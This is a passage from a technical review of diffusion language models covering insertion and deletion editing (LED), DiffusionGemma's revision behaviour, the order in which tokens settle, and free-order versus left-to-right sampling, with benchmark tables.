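The block is missing only the word "four", but six of its eight positions are wrong. To repair it by replacement, the model has to change "red" to "four", "three" to "red", "green" to "three", and so on to the end. If it makes only the first change, the text becomes "Seven apples four three green in total and", which has lost the word "red". In a block of 32 tokens, an omission near the start can require about 30 replacements.

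*Edit Flows* (2025) presents a general method for generating text through insertions, deletions and substitutions, which lets the text change length during generation. The network estimates a rate for every possible edit to the current text, and an edit with rate u has a probability of about h × u of happening within a short time h. Setting the insertion and deletion rates to zero gives the usual kind of diffusion on tokens, which keeps the length fixed.

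Training such a model is difficult because many sequences of edits lead from one text to another. *Edit-Based Flow Matching for Temporal Point Processes* (2025), which adapts the method to sequences of events, describes a solution. The program adds an empty symbol ε to both texts until they line up, for example "apples ε red" with "apples four red". Each pair of symbols then defines at most one edit. The pair (ε, four) is an insertion, a pair with ε on the right is a deletion, and a pair of different words is a substitution.

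### Levenshtein editing

In *Beyond Replacement*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) added insertion and deletion to LLaDA2.1-mini. They call the method Levenshtein Editing for Diffusion Language Models (LED). Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another.

LED gives the network two extra outputs, DEL and INS. If the network predicts DEL at a position, the program removes the token there. If it predicts INS, the program inserts a blank just before the token. The program then restores the block to its fixed length by cutting it back or adding blanks at the end.

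Ordinary training texts don't show where to insert or delete, so the program works this out by comparing a faulty draft with the correct text. It finds their longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. These shared words act as anchors. Between each pair of anchors, the program applies three rules:

1. It pairs the remaining draft words with the remaining correct words in order, and marks each draft word for replacement by its partner.
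2. If draft words are left over, it marks them DEL.
3. If correct words are left over, it marks the next anchor to the right INS.

In the apple example, the longest common subsequence is "Seven apples red three green in total". Between "apples" and "red", the correct text has "four" and the draft has nothing, so "red" receives the label INS. The "and" at the end has no counterpart and receives DEL. The repair takes two rounds:

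| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Draft | Seven apples red three green in total and |
| After INS at "red" and DEL at "and" | Seven apples □ red three green in total |
| After filling the blank | Seven apples four red three green in total |

The program inserts at most one blank between two anchors per round, so a gap of three words takes at least three rounds to open. The number of operations needed to find the alignment is proportional to the square of the block length. For a block of 32 tokens, that is roughly a thousand operations, far fewer than running the network requires.

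LED also trains the model on its own errors. Each training example goes through up to four stages, from a fully blank answer to a fully written one. To prepare the next stage, the program fills blanks with a random mix of correct tokens and the model's predictions. The correct tokens keep later stages from containing so many mistakes that training fails.

Wang, Gong and colleagues directly tested whether models can repair shifts. They took blocks that the replacement-only model had written correctly, removed a token or inserted a random one, and counted a repair only if the model restored the whole block exactly. The replacement-only model rarely succeeded, while LED succeeded far more often. Both models had trained under the same schedule with one run of the network per example, so the result is good evidence that insertion and deletion help repair shifts. The test didn't measure how often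 shifts happen in normal use.

### What LED gained and lost

For the main comparison, Wang, Gong and colleagues trained both versions from the same base model on the same 745,000 examples, with the same optimisation schedule. This baseline is better than those in most work on revision. The two versions may still have used different amounts of computation, because LED's training can run the network several times on each example. LED also combines new edits with training on the model's own drafts, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

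In normal generation, with a filling threshold of 0.5, the average over twelve benchmarks rose from 54.86 to 57.10, and tokens per forward pass rose from 6.14 to 7.05. The individual results were uneven:

| Benchmark | Subject | Replacement only | LED | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | Reasoning with unfamiliar rules | 32.88 | 44.00 | +11.12 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | 13.88 | 24.34 | +10.46 |
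| MBPP+ | Programming | 65.08 | 70.90 | +5.82 |
| C-Eval | Knowledge, in Chinese | 72.36 | 76.15 | +3.79 |
| HumanEval+ | Programming | 76.22 | 79.19 | +2.97 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 53.70 | 55.33 | +1.63 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 39.65 | 40.91 | +1.26 |
| GSM-Plus | School mathematics | 83.57 | 83.06 | −0.51 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling software functions | 65.39 | 64.85 | −0.54 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.69 | 68.39 | −1.30 |
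| OlympiadBench | Competition mathematics | 55.85 | 54.11 | −1.74 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 30.00 | 24.01 | −5.99 |

Two benchmarks account for most of the gain, and the other ten rose by about 0.5 points on average. All three programming scores improved, but all three mathematics scores fell. The fall on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of its 30 problems, so it could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that insertion and deletion help with mathematics. They may help more with programming because a single missing bracket or argument can make a whole program fail.

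The gains are also measured against a fairly weak baseline. Bie and colleagues report that the released LLaDA2.1-mini, in Quality Mode, scored higher than LED on seven of these benchmarks, including all three for programming. The released model had also gone through reinforcement learning, and the test conditions differed, so this doesn't count against LED as a method. But it is unclear whether LED would improve the best version of the model.

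LED helped most when the model wrote as fast as possible. Wang, Gong and colleagues had the model fill every blank in a block at once, then allowed up to 16 more rounds for editing. The replacement-only version averaged 27.52 across twelve benchmarks, while LED averaged 47.19 and scored higher on every one. LED recovered much of what was lost by drafting so fast, but it still scored well below the 54.86 that the replacement-only version reached in normal, slower generation.

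Longer blocks had a similar effect. Both versions had trained with blocks of 32 tokens. With blocks of 128, LED's lead grew from 2.24 points to 14.37, but its own score fell from 57.10 to 51.34. WINO followed the same pattern.

The strongest sign of a benefit beyond speed comes from repeated sampling. Wang, Gong and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and IFEval, with a strict filling threshold of 0.95. Switching editing on in the same trained network raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks. The strict threshold makes it less likely that the gain came from fixing careless drafts. However, pass@256 doesn't measure how reliable a single answer is.

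Filling every blank at once gave lower pass@1 than cautious filling, but it caught up as the number of samples grew. At 256 samples, it matched cautious filling with LED on HumanEval+ and beat it by 1.85 points on IFEval and 5.29 on MBPP+. A cautious sampler postpones uncertain tokens, which can make its answers similar. Drafting faster and repairing later seems to preserve more variety.

inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash*, a 100-billion-parameter model for agents that use software tools, uses the same editing method. Its developers trained the insertions and deletions with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. The model scored higher than Ling-2.6-flash on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service (80.3 against 76.4), and lower on SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software (30.1 against 31.9). inclusionAI doesn't compare the model with a version that lacks insertion and deletion,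 so these scores don't isolate the effect of the editing.

### How DiffusionGemma learns to revise

Uniform diffusion needs no separate training to replace tokens, because every training example already contains random wrong tokens. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes how Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma in two stages. In the fine-tuning stage, the model learned to restore blocks of 256 tokens, given the correct earlier text. In the next stage, it generated its own answers in many small steps. The training rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps.

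When DiffusionGemma generates a block, the sampler works as follows:

1. It fills the block with 256 random tokens.
2. It runs the network, which computes probabilities for every position from the whole block and all the earlier text.
3. It sharpens these probabilities with a temperature that falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the 48 possible steps, so that later choices stay closer to the likeliest token.
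4. It measures the entropy, or uncertainty, at each position. If the average is at most 0.005 and the likeliest tokens are the same as in the previous step, it outputs those tokens and stops.
5. Otherwise it draws a new token for every position and accepts them in order of certainty. It accepts a token as long as the entropies of those accepted before it add up to no more than 0.1.
6. It replaces all the other tokens with random ones and returns to step 2.

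If the four most certain positions have entropies of 0.01, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.30, the sampler accepts the first three tokens. It doesn't accept the fourth because the first three entropies add up to 0.11, which is over the limit. This limit reduces clashes such as "New Angeles".

The sampler accepts a word for only one step at a time. If the network's confidence in "Eight" later drops, the sampler replaces it with a random word, and can accept "Seven" once the network's confidence in that is high enough. The network also receives a summary of its previous predictions (self-conditioning), so randomising a word doesn't erase all the information about that position.

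After the fine-tuning stage alone, the model could replace any token but still often got stuck repeating the same ones when limited to 48 steps. Its scores kept improving up to 192 steps, when it settled little more than one token per step. The later stage raised its average score on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench by 10 points and increased tokens per forward pass from 5 to nearly 20. After that stage, using more than 48 steps improved its scores little.

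These gains came from reinforcement learning and training for speed together, so they don't measure the value of revision. Google DeepMind also didn't train a matching model that couldn't revise.

A Sudoku experiment in the same report shows how much revision depends on what the model has learned. Before training on the puzzles, DiffusionGemma solved none of them, although it took about 41 steps on average and could change any cell in the current block at each step. After LoRA fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% and took about 11 steps.

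## What models change while they generate

A model that can change any token may still change very few. Researchers check this by saving the draft after every step and comparing the versions. The network's guess for a position may change many times before the sampler accepts a token there. These changes are ordinary drafting rather than revision, and plain masked models make them too.

### The order in which tokens settle

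Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, traced 600 DiffusionGemma replies, five to each of 120 prompts. The prompts covered school mathematics, two kinds of programming task, short factual questions, open-ended requests and structured data in JSON. For each position, they recorded the step at which the sampler first accepted a token. They calculated Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 if the sampler first accepts tokens strictly from left to right, 0 if position makes no difference and −1 if it accepts them strictly from right to left.

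The average τ_b was between 0.43 and 0.60 for every kind of prompt except JSON, where it was −0.04. In the JSON replies, 72% of token pairs settled in the same step, which left little order to measure. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics replies into stretches of 64 tokens, τ_b rose to 0.91. DiffusionGemma therefore works through a reply roughly from left to right, but settles neighbouring tokens in a mixed order.

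These figures leave out the end-of-text markers that fill the unused part of a block. The markers settle first, and including them would have given a τ_b of about −0.9. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, found that the markers give an early estimate of the reply's length. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, the model predicted after one step that the reply would end by about position 55, and the finished reply had 50 tokens.

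*Blurring the Block Boundaries* (Mann, Fhima and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger left-to-right tendency within blocks. The median τ_b was 0.76 on HumanEval+ and 0.84 on GPQA-Diamond for DiffusionGemma, and 0.62 and 0.90 for LLaDA2.1-mini.

At least part of the order in which tokens settle comes from the sampler. In *Sumi*, Ye, Kudo and colleagues (2026) trained a uniform diffusion model with 7 billion parameters from scratch and ran it with two samplers. Tokens settled in a visible order with the sampler that chose positions by confidence, but in almost no order with the one that followed the random updates of the diffusion process.

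### How often an accepted token changes

In the 600 DiffusionGemma replies, the sampler withdrew an accepted token 4,524 times, an average of 7.5 per reply. The median was 2, and 220 replies had no withdrawals. These counts overstate revision, because a withdrawn token can come back unchanged, as most did when samplers remasked LLaDA's tokens.

Mann and colleagues compared the first token accepted at each position with the final one on all 164 HumanEval+ problems. In DiffusionGemma, 633 of 237,496 tokens (0.27%) differed, or about four per problem. In LLaDA2.1-mini, 1,441 of 51,520 (2.80%) differed, or about nine per problem.

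The models changed more of their accepted tokens when they started the next block while the current one was still changing, which was done to save time. DiffusionGemma later changed 1.98% of the tokens it accepted during this overlap, about seven times the usual share, but its average accuracy on ten benchmarks fell by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the model can correct a draft when the text before it changes, and that it has little to correct when that text is already final.

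Once all positions in a block have tokens, LLaDA2.1's sampler forces extra editing steps to check the text for errors. On HumanEval+, these steps made up 39% of the steps in the mini model's first block.

Even a few changes can matter, especially in code. *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) examines PURL, a training method that teaches a diffusion model to correct wrong tokens and keep right ones. In 1,037 traces, 98.72% of positions kept their first token, and 31% of the traces contained no changes. Changes were 4.4 times as dense in the working parts of a program as in function headers and descriptions.

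Researchers have to compare results with and without revision to tell whether a change helped, because its location doesn't show this. In all four comparisons, revision improved PURL's program execution rates, with an average of only 1.17 to 2.07 changes per response.

Extra opportunities to revise did nothing for Sumi. Ye, Kudo and colleagues let the model finish its answers and then continue for up to seven more passes, on 30 questions from each of four tests:

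| Test | Extra steps that overwrote a token | Final tokens that differed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58% | 1.0% | 1 of 30 |
| HumanEval | 89% | 0.2% | 0 of 30 |
| MBPP | 100% | 0.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Logic puzzles | 100% | 0.1% | 0 of 30 |

Most overwritten tokens changed and then changed back. Accuracy stayed the same on every test, even though Sumi solves only about a third of GSM8K problems and so had many wrong answers to correct. The first column alone is therefore weak evidence that Sumi corrects itself. However, the samples are small, and the extra steps did not target likely errors.

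### Right answers that disappear

In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) looked for correct answers in LLaDA's intermediate drafts. At each step, they read the answer from the complete draft, including guesses the sampler was about to discard. In one mathematics problem, the draft contained the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64, but the final answer was 2.

They measured how often the final answer was right and how often at least one draft was. They also tried a vote among all the drafts, in which later drafts counted for more:

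| Test | Answer length in tokens | Final answer right | At least one draft right | Right after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 70.1% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2% | 80.3% | 78.9% |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 28.4% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 35.8% | 47.2% | 36.2% |
| Countdown | 128 | 20.3% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Countdown | 512 | 16.4% | 21.1% | 16.4% |

With 128 tokens, LLaDA reached the right answer and then lost it on 12% of GSM8K problems, which made up 38% of the problems it got wrong. With 512 tokens, this loss fell to 2.1 points on GSM8K but stayed above 11 points on MATH-500.

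These losses are smaller than they look. A run with 64 drafts has 64 chances to contain the right answer, sometimes by luck, and a user wouldn't know which draft to keep. The vote recovered only 1.6 of the 12 points. On GSM8K with 256 tokens, giving every draft an equal vote lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, because early drafts contain more mistakes.

Plain LLaDA can't change a token it has accepted, so at least part of each lost answer was still only a guess for a blank, and the losses weren't revision in the strict sense. Models that do edit accepted tokens provide clearer evidence that revision can destroy a right answer. In Yao's example, LLaDA2.1 overwrote the correct first digit of 857.

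Wang, Fang and colleagues then trained LLaDA to change its answer less. They grouped the answers from each run's drafts by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if every draft gives the same answer. The training rewarded low entropy and did not use the correct answers.

Training that rewarded stability raised average accuracy on Countdown over the three answer lengths from 21.0% to 45.7%, compared with 36.1% for training that rewarded correct answers. This gain is striking because the puzzle requires trying out combinations. But the gains on GSM8K were 2 points or less, and accuracy on Sudoku with 512 tokens fell from 5.5% to 3.3%. The scores also come from the best of many versions saved during training, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

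### Answers that settle early

When a model's final answer is correct, its best guesses have often matched that answer for some time before it finishes generating. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded when LLaDA's best guesses first matched the correct answer on GSM8K, including only problems where the final output contained the correct answer.

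The result depends heavily on how the sampler fills the blanks. When it filled all 256 positions in random order, 97.2% of these answers had appeared by the halfway point. With LLaDA's usual confidence rule and blocks of 32, only 24.2% had. Adding the word "Answer:" near the end of the text, to mark where the answer would go, raised this to 75.8%.

The 97.2% figure therefore comes from random filling, an unusual setting that is also less accurate. In a separate GSM8K comparison, random filling scored 63.8% and the confidence rule 71.3%. The 97.2% figure is also based on when the right answer first appeared, and that answer could have disappeared and returned before the end.

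A better test is to stop early and see what is lost. Li, Zhou and colleagues built a stopping rule called Prophet, which compares the network's scores for the two most likely tokens at each position of the answer. When the average gap between them is large enough, Prophet fills all the remaining blanks at once. The required gap falls from 7.5 to 2.5 as generation proceeds, so stopping very early takes much stronger evidence.

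On GSM8K, LLaDA scored 77.9% with Prophet after about 160 steps, compared with 77.1% after the full 256. Dream scored 89.0% on Sudoku with or without Prophet, but Prophet reduced the number of steps by a factor of 3.4. LLaDA's HumanEval score also stayed at 30.5%, but the number of steps fell by a factor of only 1.2, because a program has no short answer that can settle before the rest. Stopping early lowered some other scores, including LLaDA's on WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, which fell by 3.3 points.

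Many late steps therefore have no effect on whether the answer is right. In LLaDA and Dream, those steps mostly fill in the rest of the text, so this is not direct evidence that late revision is useless. But it is consistent with the result for Sumi, where the extra steps were used for revision and also made no difference.

The LLaDA results suggest that continuing to refine a draft improves answers on average but makes some worse. In the GSM8K runs with 128 tokens, LLaDA ended with a wrong answer on about 15% of the problems it had right at some point. Stopping at the right time would avoid some of these errors, but that requires a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

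Confidence provides such a signal only on some tasks. Asaria and colleagues sorted DiffusionGemma's replies by how uncertain the network was when the sampler accepted their tokens. On GSM8K, the most certain third of replies were all correct, compared with 62% of the least certain third. On factual questions, 88% of the most certain third and 91% of the least certain third were correct, so confidence did not help identify mistakes. A sampler that reopens uncertain tokens would probably miss many false facts.

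### What the intermediate drafts contain

DiffusionGemma carries a self-conditioning summary of its previous predictions from one step to the next, as well as the visible tokens. The summary is an average of the vectors that represent the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, the summary is 0.6 times the vector for "9" plus 0.4 times the vector for "8". The visible draft might contain a "9", or a random word, for several steps while the probability of "8" rises.

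Engels and colleagues tested how much information this signal needs to carry. They removed the contribution of every token with a probability of 0.03 or less, and the model's scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. They then examined the remaining tokens in replies to 800 chat prompts. Even in the first steps, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled a word within ten positions of them in the final text.

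So the hidden signal seems to consist mostly of guesses at the final text, which makes it reasonable to read the drafts as work in progress. However, the test for a match was fairly loose, and some tokens still failed it. A trace also can't show an answer that the network computes and discards within a single step.

Their best example of later text correcting earlier text resembles the −25 problem. They asked the model how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to answer before giving its reasoning. At step 3, the model split its probability between one-digit and two-digit answers, and 12 was the most likely two-digit answer. At step 4, the most likely answer was 9. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots of 400 and 800 and changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

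The timing suggests that the reasoning caused the correction. To establish this, researchers would have to alter the reasoning during generation and see whether the answer changed. Engels and colleagues list such experiments as future work, along with measuring how often these corrections happen.

They also saw the model settle on a wrong answer too early and then fail to change it, even after writing reasoning that supported a different answer. This was common when the new answer would have had a different length, because every later word would have had to move.

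A visible change can also be part of a calculation. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text didn't show the 3. A simple count of edits would record this as a corrected error, although the 3 was the right digit and the later terms depended on it. On some attempts, "Gold" never ranked higher than second or third among the model's predictions, and the 3 stayed.

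## Free order against left-to-right order in the same model

A masked diffusion model can fill its blanks in any order, including strictly left to right. Researchers can therefore run the same trained model in free order and left to right, then compare the answers. Because plain masked models don't revise blanks they have already filled, the comparison tests only the effect of the order.

Free order helps a lot with Sudoku. In written mathematics and code, the usual free-order sampler does about as well as left-to-right writing, or better, on a single attempt, but left-to-right writing solves more problems when the model gets many attempts.

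### Sudoku and Countdown

A left-to-right model has to fill in a Sudoku grid from the top-left corner, even if the first empty cell depends on most of the others. A person starts with a cell that has only one possible digit, and each new digit narrows the choices elsewhere. A masked model can do the same by starting with the cells where its predictions are clearest.

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the order this way raised trained masked models' accuracy on Sudoku from under 7% to about 90%. The networks stayed the same, so the whole gain came from the order. The masked models also beat left-to-right models with seven times as many parameters, even though the team had trained the larger models to follow a good solving order.

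This flexibility makes training harder. A masked model has to train on every combination of blanks, and some of these problems are too hard to compute, such as predicting a digit long before the cells that determine it are filled in. A good order lets the model avoid these problems when it generates.

In the number puzzle Countdown, a model can make 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17 by writing 97 − 38 = 59, then 59 − 17 = 42, then 42 ÷ 3 = 14. As in the path-star task, the first step is the hard one, because nothing in the first equation shows whether 59 will lead to 14.

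*Beyond Autoregression* (2024) reports much higher scores for a small diffusion model called MGDM than for its left-to-right counterpart:

| Puzzle | Diffusion model | Left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 91.5% | 45.8% |
| Sudoku | 100% | 20.7% |

The two models were trained separately, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of order. The paper attributes the gap to the training objective, which trains the network on each difficult step with many different parts of the solution hidden.

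The Countdown advantage also depends on the set-up. *LaDiR* (2025) reports that MGDM's accuracy falls from 91.5% with four numbers to 46.6% with five. The paper also fine-tuned two general models with 8 billion parameters on the puzzle, the left-to-right LLaMA and the diffusion model LLaDA. Its own method, which adds diffusion to a language model in a different way, beat LLaMA by more than 25% and LLaDA by more than 20%. LLaMA and LLaDA were therefore probably much closer to each other than the two small models were.

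LoRA fine-tuning raised DiffusionGemma's Sudoku score from 0% to 84.4% by training only 8 million of its 25 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the whole network did only slightly better, solving just over 85% of 4,096 new puzzles. The 0% starting score exaggerates the gain, because the original model also had trouble with the format. In the example shown in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, it wrote a faulty grid in its reasoning channel and never gave an answer.

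Google DeepMind doesn't report how well a left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same puzzles performs, so the result doesn't show that diffusion was necessary. The result also can't separate the effect of free order from that of revision, because the whole grid fits in one block of 256 tokens, where DiffusionGemma can both fill in digits in any order and change them.

### The flexibility trap

In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two orders on ordinary reasoning tasks. They tested LLaDA, its later version LLaDA 1.5, and Dream on GSM8K, MATH-500, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote up to 256 tokens, one per step, at a temperature of 0.6. In free order, it used LLaDA's confidence rule to choose which blank to fill within blocks of 32 tokens. In left-to-right order, it always filled the leftmost blank.

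The results for LLaDA show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Free order, pass@1 | Left to right, pass@1 | Free order, pass@128 | Left to right, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| MBPP | 40.7% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 78.7% |

Free order did better than left-to-right order on all four benchmarks with one attempt, but worse on all four with 128. With 1,024 attempts, LLaDA solved 35 HumanEval problems (21.3%) only in left-to-right order and one (0.6%) only in free order.

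LLaDA did worse on HumanEval when it had more freedom to choose the order in which it generated tokens. Its pass@8, pass@32 and pass@128 scores all fell as the block size increased from one token, which forces left-to-right order. Some of this drop may come from the distorted confidence that Frković and colleagues found with long blocks.

Writing in random order did not solve the problem. On HumanEval, its pass@128 was 64.9% and its pass@1 was only 12.4%. In a random order, the model may have to write the thirtieth word when it knows only the first, which often produces broken text.

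### Postponed connectives

Ni and colleagues found that many of the words the free-order sampler kept postponing were connectives and openings such as "Therefore", "Since" and "Let". These words often determine what kind of step comes next, so the network is usually uncertain about them. Because the sampler selects high-confidence predictions first, it fills in easier text further on before returning to the connective. By then, the surrounding text leaves only one or two words that fit.

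The model's average uncertainty over all tokens was about the same in both orders, but its uncertainty about connectives was much lower when it finally wrote them in free order than when it wrote them left to right. Ni and colleagues call this drop "entropy degradation".

*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that could use either of two Python libraries, numpy or statistics. A left-to-right model chooses between them when it writes the import line at the top. The free-order sampler may first fill in parts of the function body that assume numpy, which leaves no real choice at the import line.

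They also tested whether such uncertain words affect the rest of the solution. They took the most uncertain 1% of positions, tried each of the five most likely tokens at each position, and had LLaDA's usual sampler complete the text. The share of these positions that led to at least two different valid outcomes ranged from 44% on GSM8K to 79% on the MATH problems, so many of these words change how the solution continues.

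Losing such choices hardly matters if the most likely approach works. But suppose only a less likely one does. A sampler that tries it 10% of the time has about a 99.9% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts (1 − 0.9⁶⁴), compared with about 6% for a sampler that tries it 0.1% of the time.

### Training in left-to-right order

Variety matters for reinforcement learning because a model can only learn from correct answers that it sometimes finds. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer with reward r receives the score

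A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

GRPO also needs the probability of each answer. A left-to-right model gives this exactly, as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. A model with free order could have written the same answer in a vast number of orders, so most methods for diffusion models only approximate its probability.

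Ni and colleagues avoided both problems with JustGRPO, which has LLaDA write from left to right during this training and return to its usual free-order sampler afterwards. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 89.1%. Three other training methods, which they reran under similar conditions, reached 83.8% to 86.9%. On MATH-500, JustGRPO reached 45.1% and the best of the three reached 41.8%.

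Exact probabilities alone don't explain the gain. A variant of JustGRPO with a fixed random order also had them, but it reached only 82.2% on GSM8K. Since random order produces so much broken text, this result shows that left to right is better than a very poor training order, but not that it is the best one.

LLaDOU, which adds a trained component for choosing positions, scored 88.1% on GSM8K and 59.1% on HumanEval. JustGRPO, which trains the model left to right, scored 49.4% on HumanEval. A learned order may suit code better than left-to-right training, though the training conditions differed.

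### The rule for choosing positions

Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*, argue that postponing uncertain words does little harm. They blame LLaDA's rule for deciding which token to keep. Researchers use the name "confidence-based" for two different samplers:

- **Drawing first.** The sampler draws a token for every blank, keeps the one with the highest probability and discards the rest. This is LLaDA's rule, which Ni and colleagues used for their main results.
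- **Choosing first.** The sampler picks the blank where the likeliest token has the highest probability. It then draws a token for that blank and keeps it, even if the draw produces an unlikely one.

The two samplers give the same text at a temperature of 0, because every draw produces the most likely token, but their outputs differ greatly at higher temperatures.

Suppose a function should use numpy 60% of the time and statistics 40%, and any of ten blanks would reveal the choice. A sampler that chooses a blank and then draws a token for it gets statistics 40% of the time, whichever blank it starts with. The import line then follows from that choice, so filling it in later does no harm. A sampler that draws a token for every blank and then keeps the most probable one will keep numpy if it appears even once. It gets statistics only if all ten draws produce it, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰,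 or about one in 10,000.

If the likeliest token has probability c at each of m blanks, a sampler that chooses a blank before drawing a token writes a less likely token with probability 1 − c. A sampler that draws a token for every blank before choosing which one to keep does so with probability (1 − c)^m. The formulas assume that all the blanks have the same probabilities, which is unrealistic, but LLaDA behaved similarly. On GSM8K, with blocks of 32 and a temperature of 1.2, 36.2% of the tokens it wrote were not its likeliest choice when the sampler chose the blank first, compared with 1.1% when it drew the tokens first.

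Jeon and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same four benchmarks with LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5, using 64 attempts per problem. The choose-first sampler had about the same pass@k as left-to-right writing. Because this sampler also tends to pick high-confidence positions, it should postpone connectives too, so postponement is unlikely to be the main cause of the trap.

This also helps explain an earlier finding by Ni and colleagues that free order needed a higher temperature than left-to-right writing, and still solved fewer HumanEval problems over many attempts when each order had its best temperature. At a higher temperature, a sampler that draws tokens before choosing which to keep proposes more unusual tokens, but it rejects nearly all of them.

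Free order may give better single answers partly for the same reason, since it nearly always keeps the most likely token, which works like a low temperature. On HumanEval, LLaDA's left-to-right pass@1 was 26.8% at temperature 0.8 in Olausson and colleagues' tests and 34.5% at 0.6 in Ni and colleagues' tests. Its free-order scores were nearly the same in both sets of tests, at 41.8% and 40.5%.

Ni and colleagues also tried ranking positions in other ways, which narrowed the gap in pass@k but didn't close it. Jeon and colleagues found that several papers describe such samplers as choosing positions before drawing tokens, while the published code draws tokens first.

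### Using free order to add variety

Jeon and colleagues then used free order deliberately. Their method, Entropy-Guided Initialization (EGI), writes the first token at the position where the network is most uncertain, using a temperature of 0.9, and then continues at 0.6.

This single change raised pass@k above that of left-to-right writing, most clearly on GSM8K and HumanEval. With 64 attempts on HumanEval, EGI scored 69.7 against 54.5 for left-to-right writing on a measure that gives more weight to problems the model fails on its first try. Raising the temperature of the first token in left-to-right order had little effect, so the choice of position seems to matter.

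EGI also helped in training. Jeon and colleagues tested it in three reinforcement learning methods, including JustGRPO, and it scored higher than left-to-right writing in all twelve comparisons with the same amount of computation. The largest gain was on GSM8K, from 81.7% to 85.3%, while the gains on the coding benchmarks were only two or three problems each. These scores come from the best of ten saved versions of each model. Both GSM8K scores are lower than JustGRPO's original 89.1%, probably in part because Jeon and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters.

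Olausson and colleagues' sampler, like LLaDA's, draws a token for each blank before choosing which blank to fill, but it makes that choice by weighted random selection. If the token drawn for a blank has probability c, the sampler selects that blank with a probability proportional to c^(1/T), where T is a "position temperature". For example, if T = 1 and the tokens drawn for two blanks have probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, it picks the less certain one a quarter of the time. As T approaches 0, the sampler approaches LLaDA's rule of picking the most certain token, and as T grows, the order approaches uniformly random.

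The results on HumanEval show the benefit and the cost:

| Model | Sampler | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Left to right | 26.8% | 56.3% | 76.8% |
| LLaDA | Usual free order | 41.8% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| LLaDA | Softened free order | 25.9% | 55.4% | 76.2% |
| Dream | Left to right | 43.6% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Dream | Usual free order | 57.0% | 76.3% | 87.2% |
| Dream | Softened free order | 32.8% | 70.6% | 87.2% |

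On LLaDA, softening the rule recovered nearly all of the lost coverage but removed free order's advantage on single attempts. On Dream, it lowered pass@1 by 24 points and did not improve results at 64 attempts. The method worked less well on two other models that had started as left-to-right models and received relatively little diffusion training. Olausson and colleagues suspect that such models can't handle unusual orders.

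Their strongest case for free order is that it needs less computation. With LLaDA, a version of the sampler that fills several blanks at once needed about 62 runs of the network per HumanEval answer, while left-to-right order needed 241. It solved 73.8% of the problems in 96 attempts, using about 6,000 runs per problem, compared with 71.3% in 32 attempts and about 7,700 runs for left-to-right order. This comparison applies only to diffusion models, because each run of an ordinary left-to-right model takes much less computation.

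When the researchers trained LLaDA for 72 hours with each sampler, the faster free-order samplers produced models that matched or beat the one trained with left-to-right answers. But a plain threshold rule without the softening often did about as well as their own rule, so speed may have mattered more than variety.

Together, the replies show that free order doesn't have to reduce the range of solutions a model finds. The evidence that it improves on left-to-right writing is weaker, because it comes mainly from one method tested on two closely related models.

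### How puzzles differ from written reasoning

A well-made Sudoku has one solution, so if the model is confident because only one digit fits a cell, filling that cell first can't rule out the right answer. In written reasoning, the model may be confident about a bracket or a routine phrase that gives little indication of whether the approach is right. Several approaches may also work, and writing later text first can commit the model to one before it has evaluated the others.

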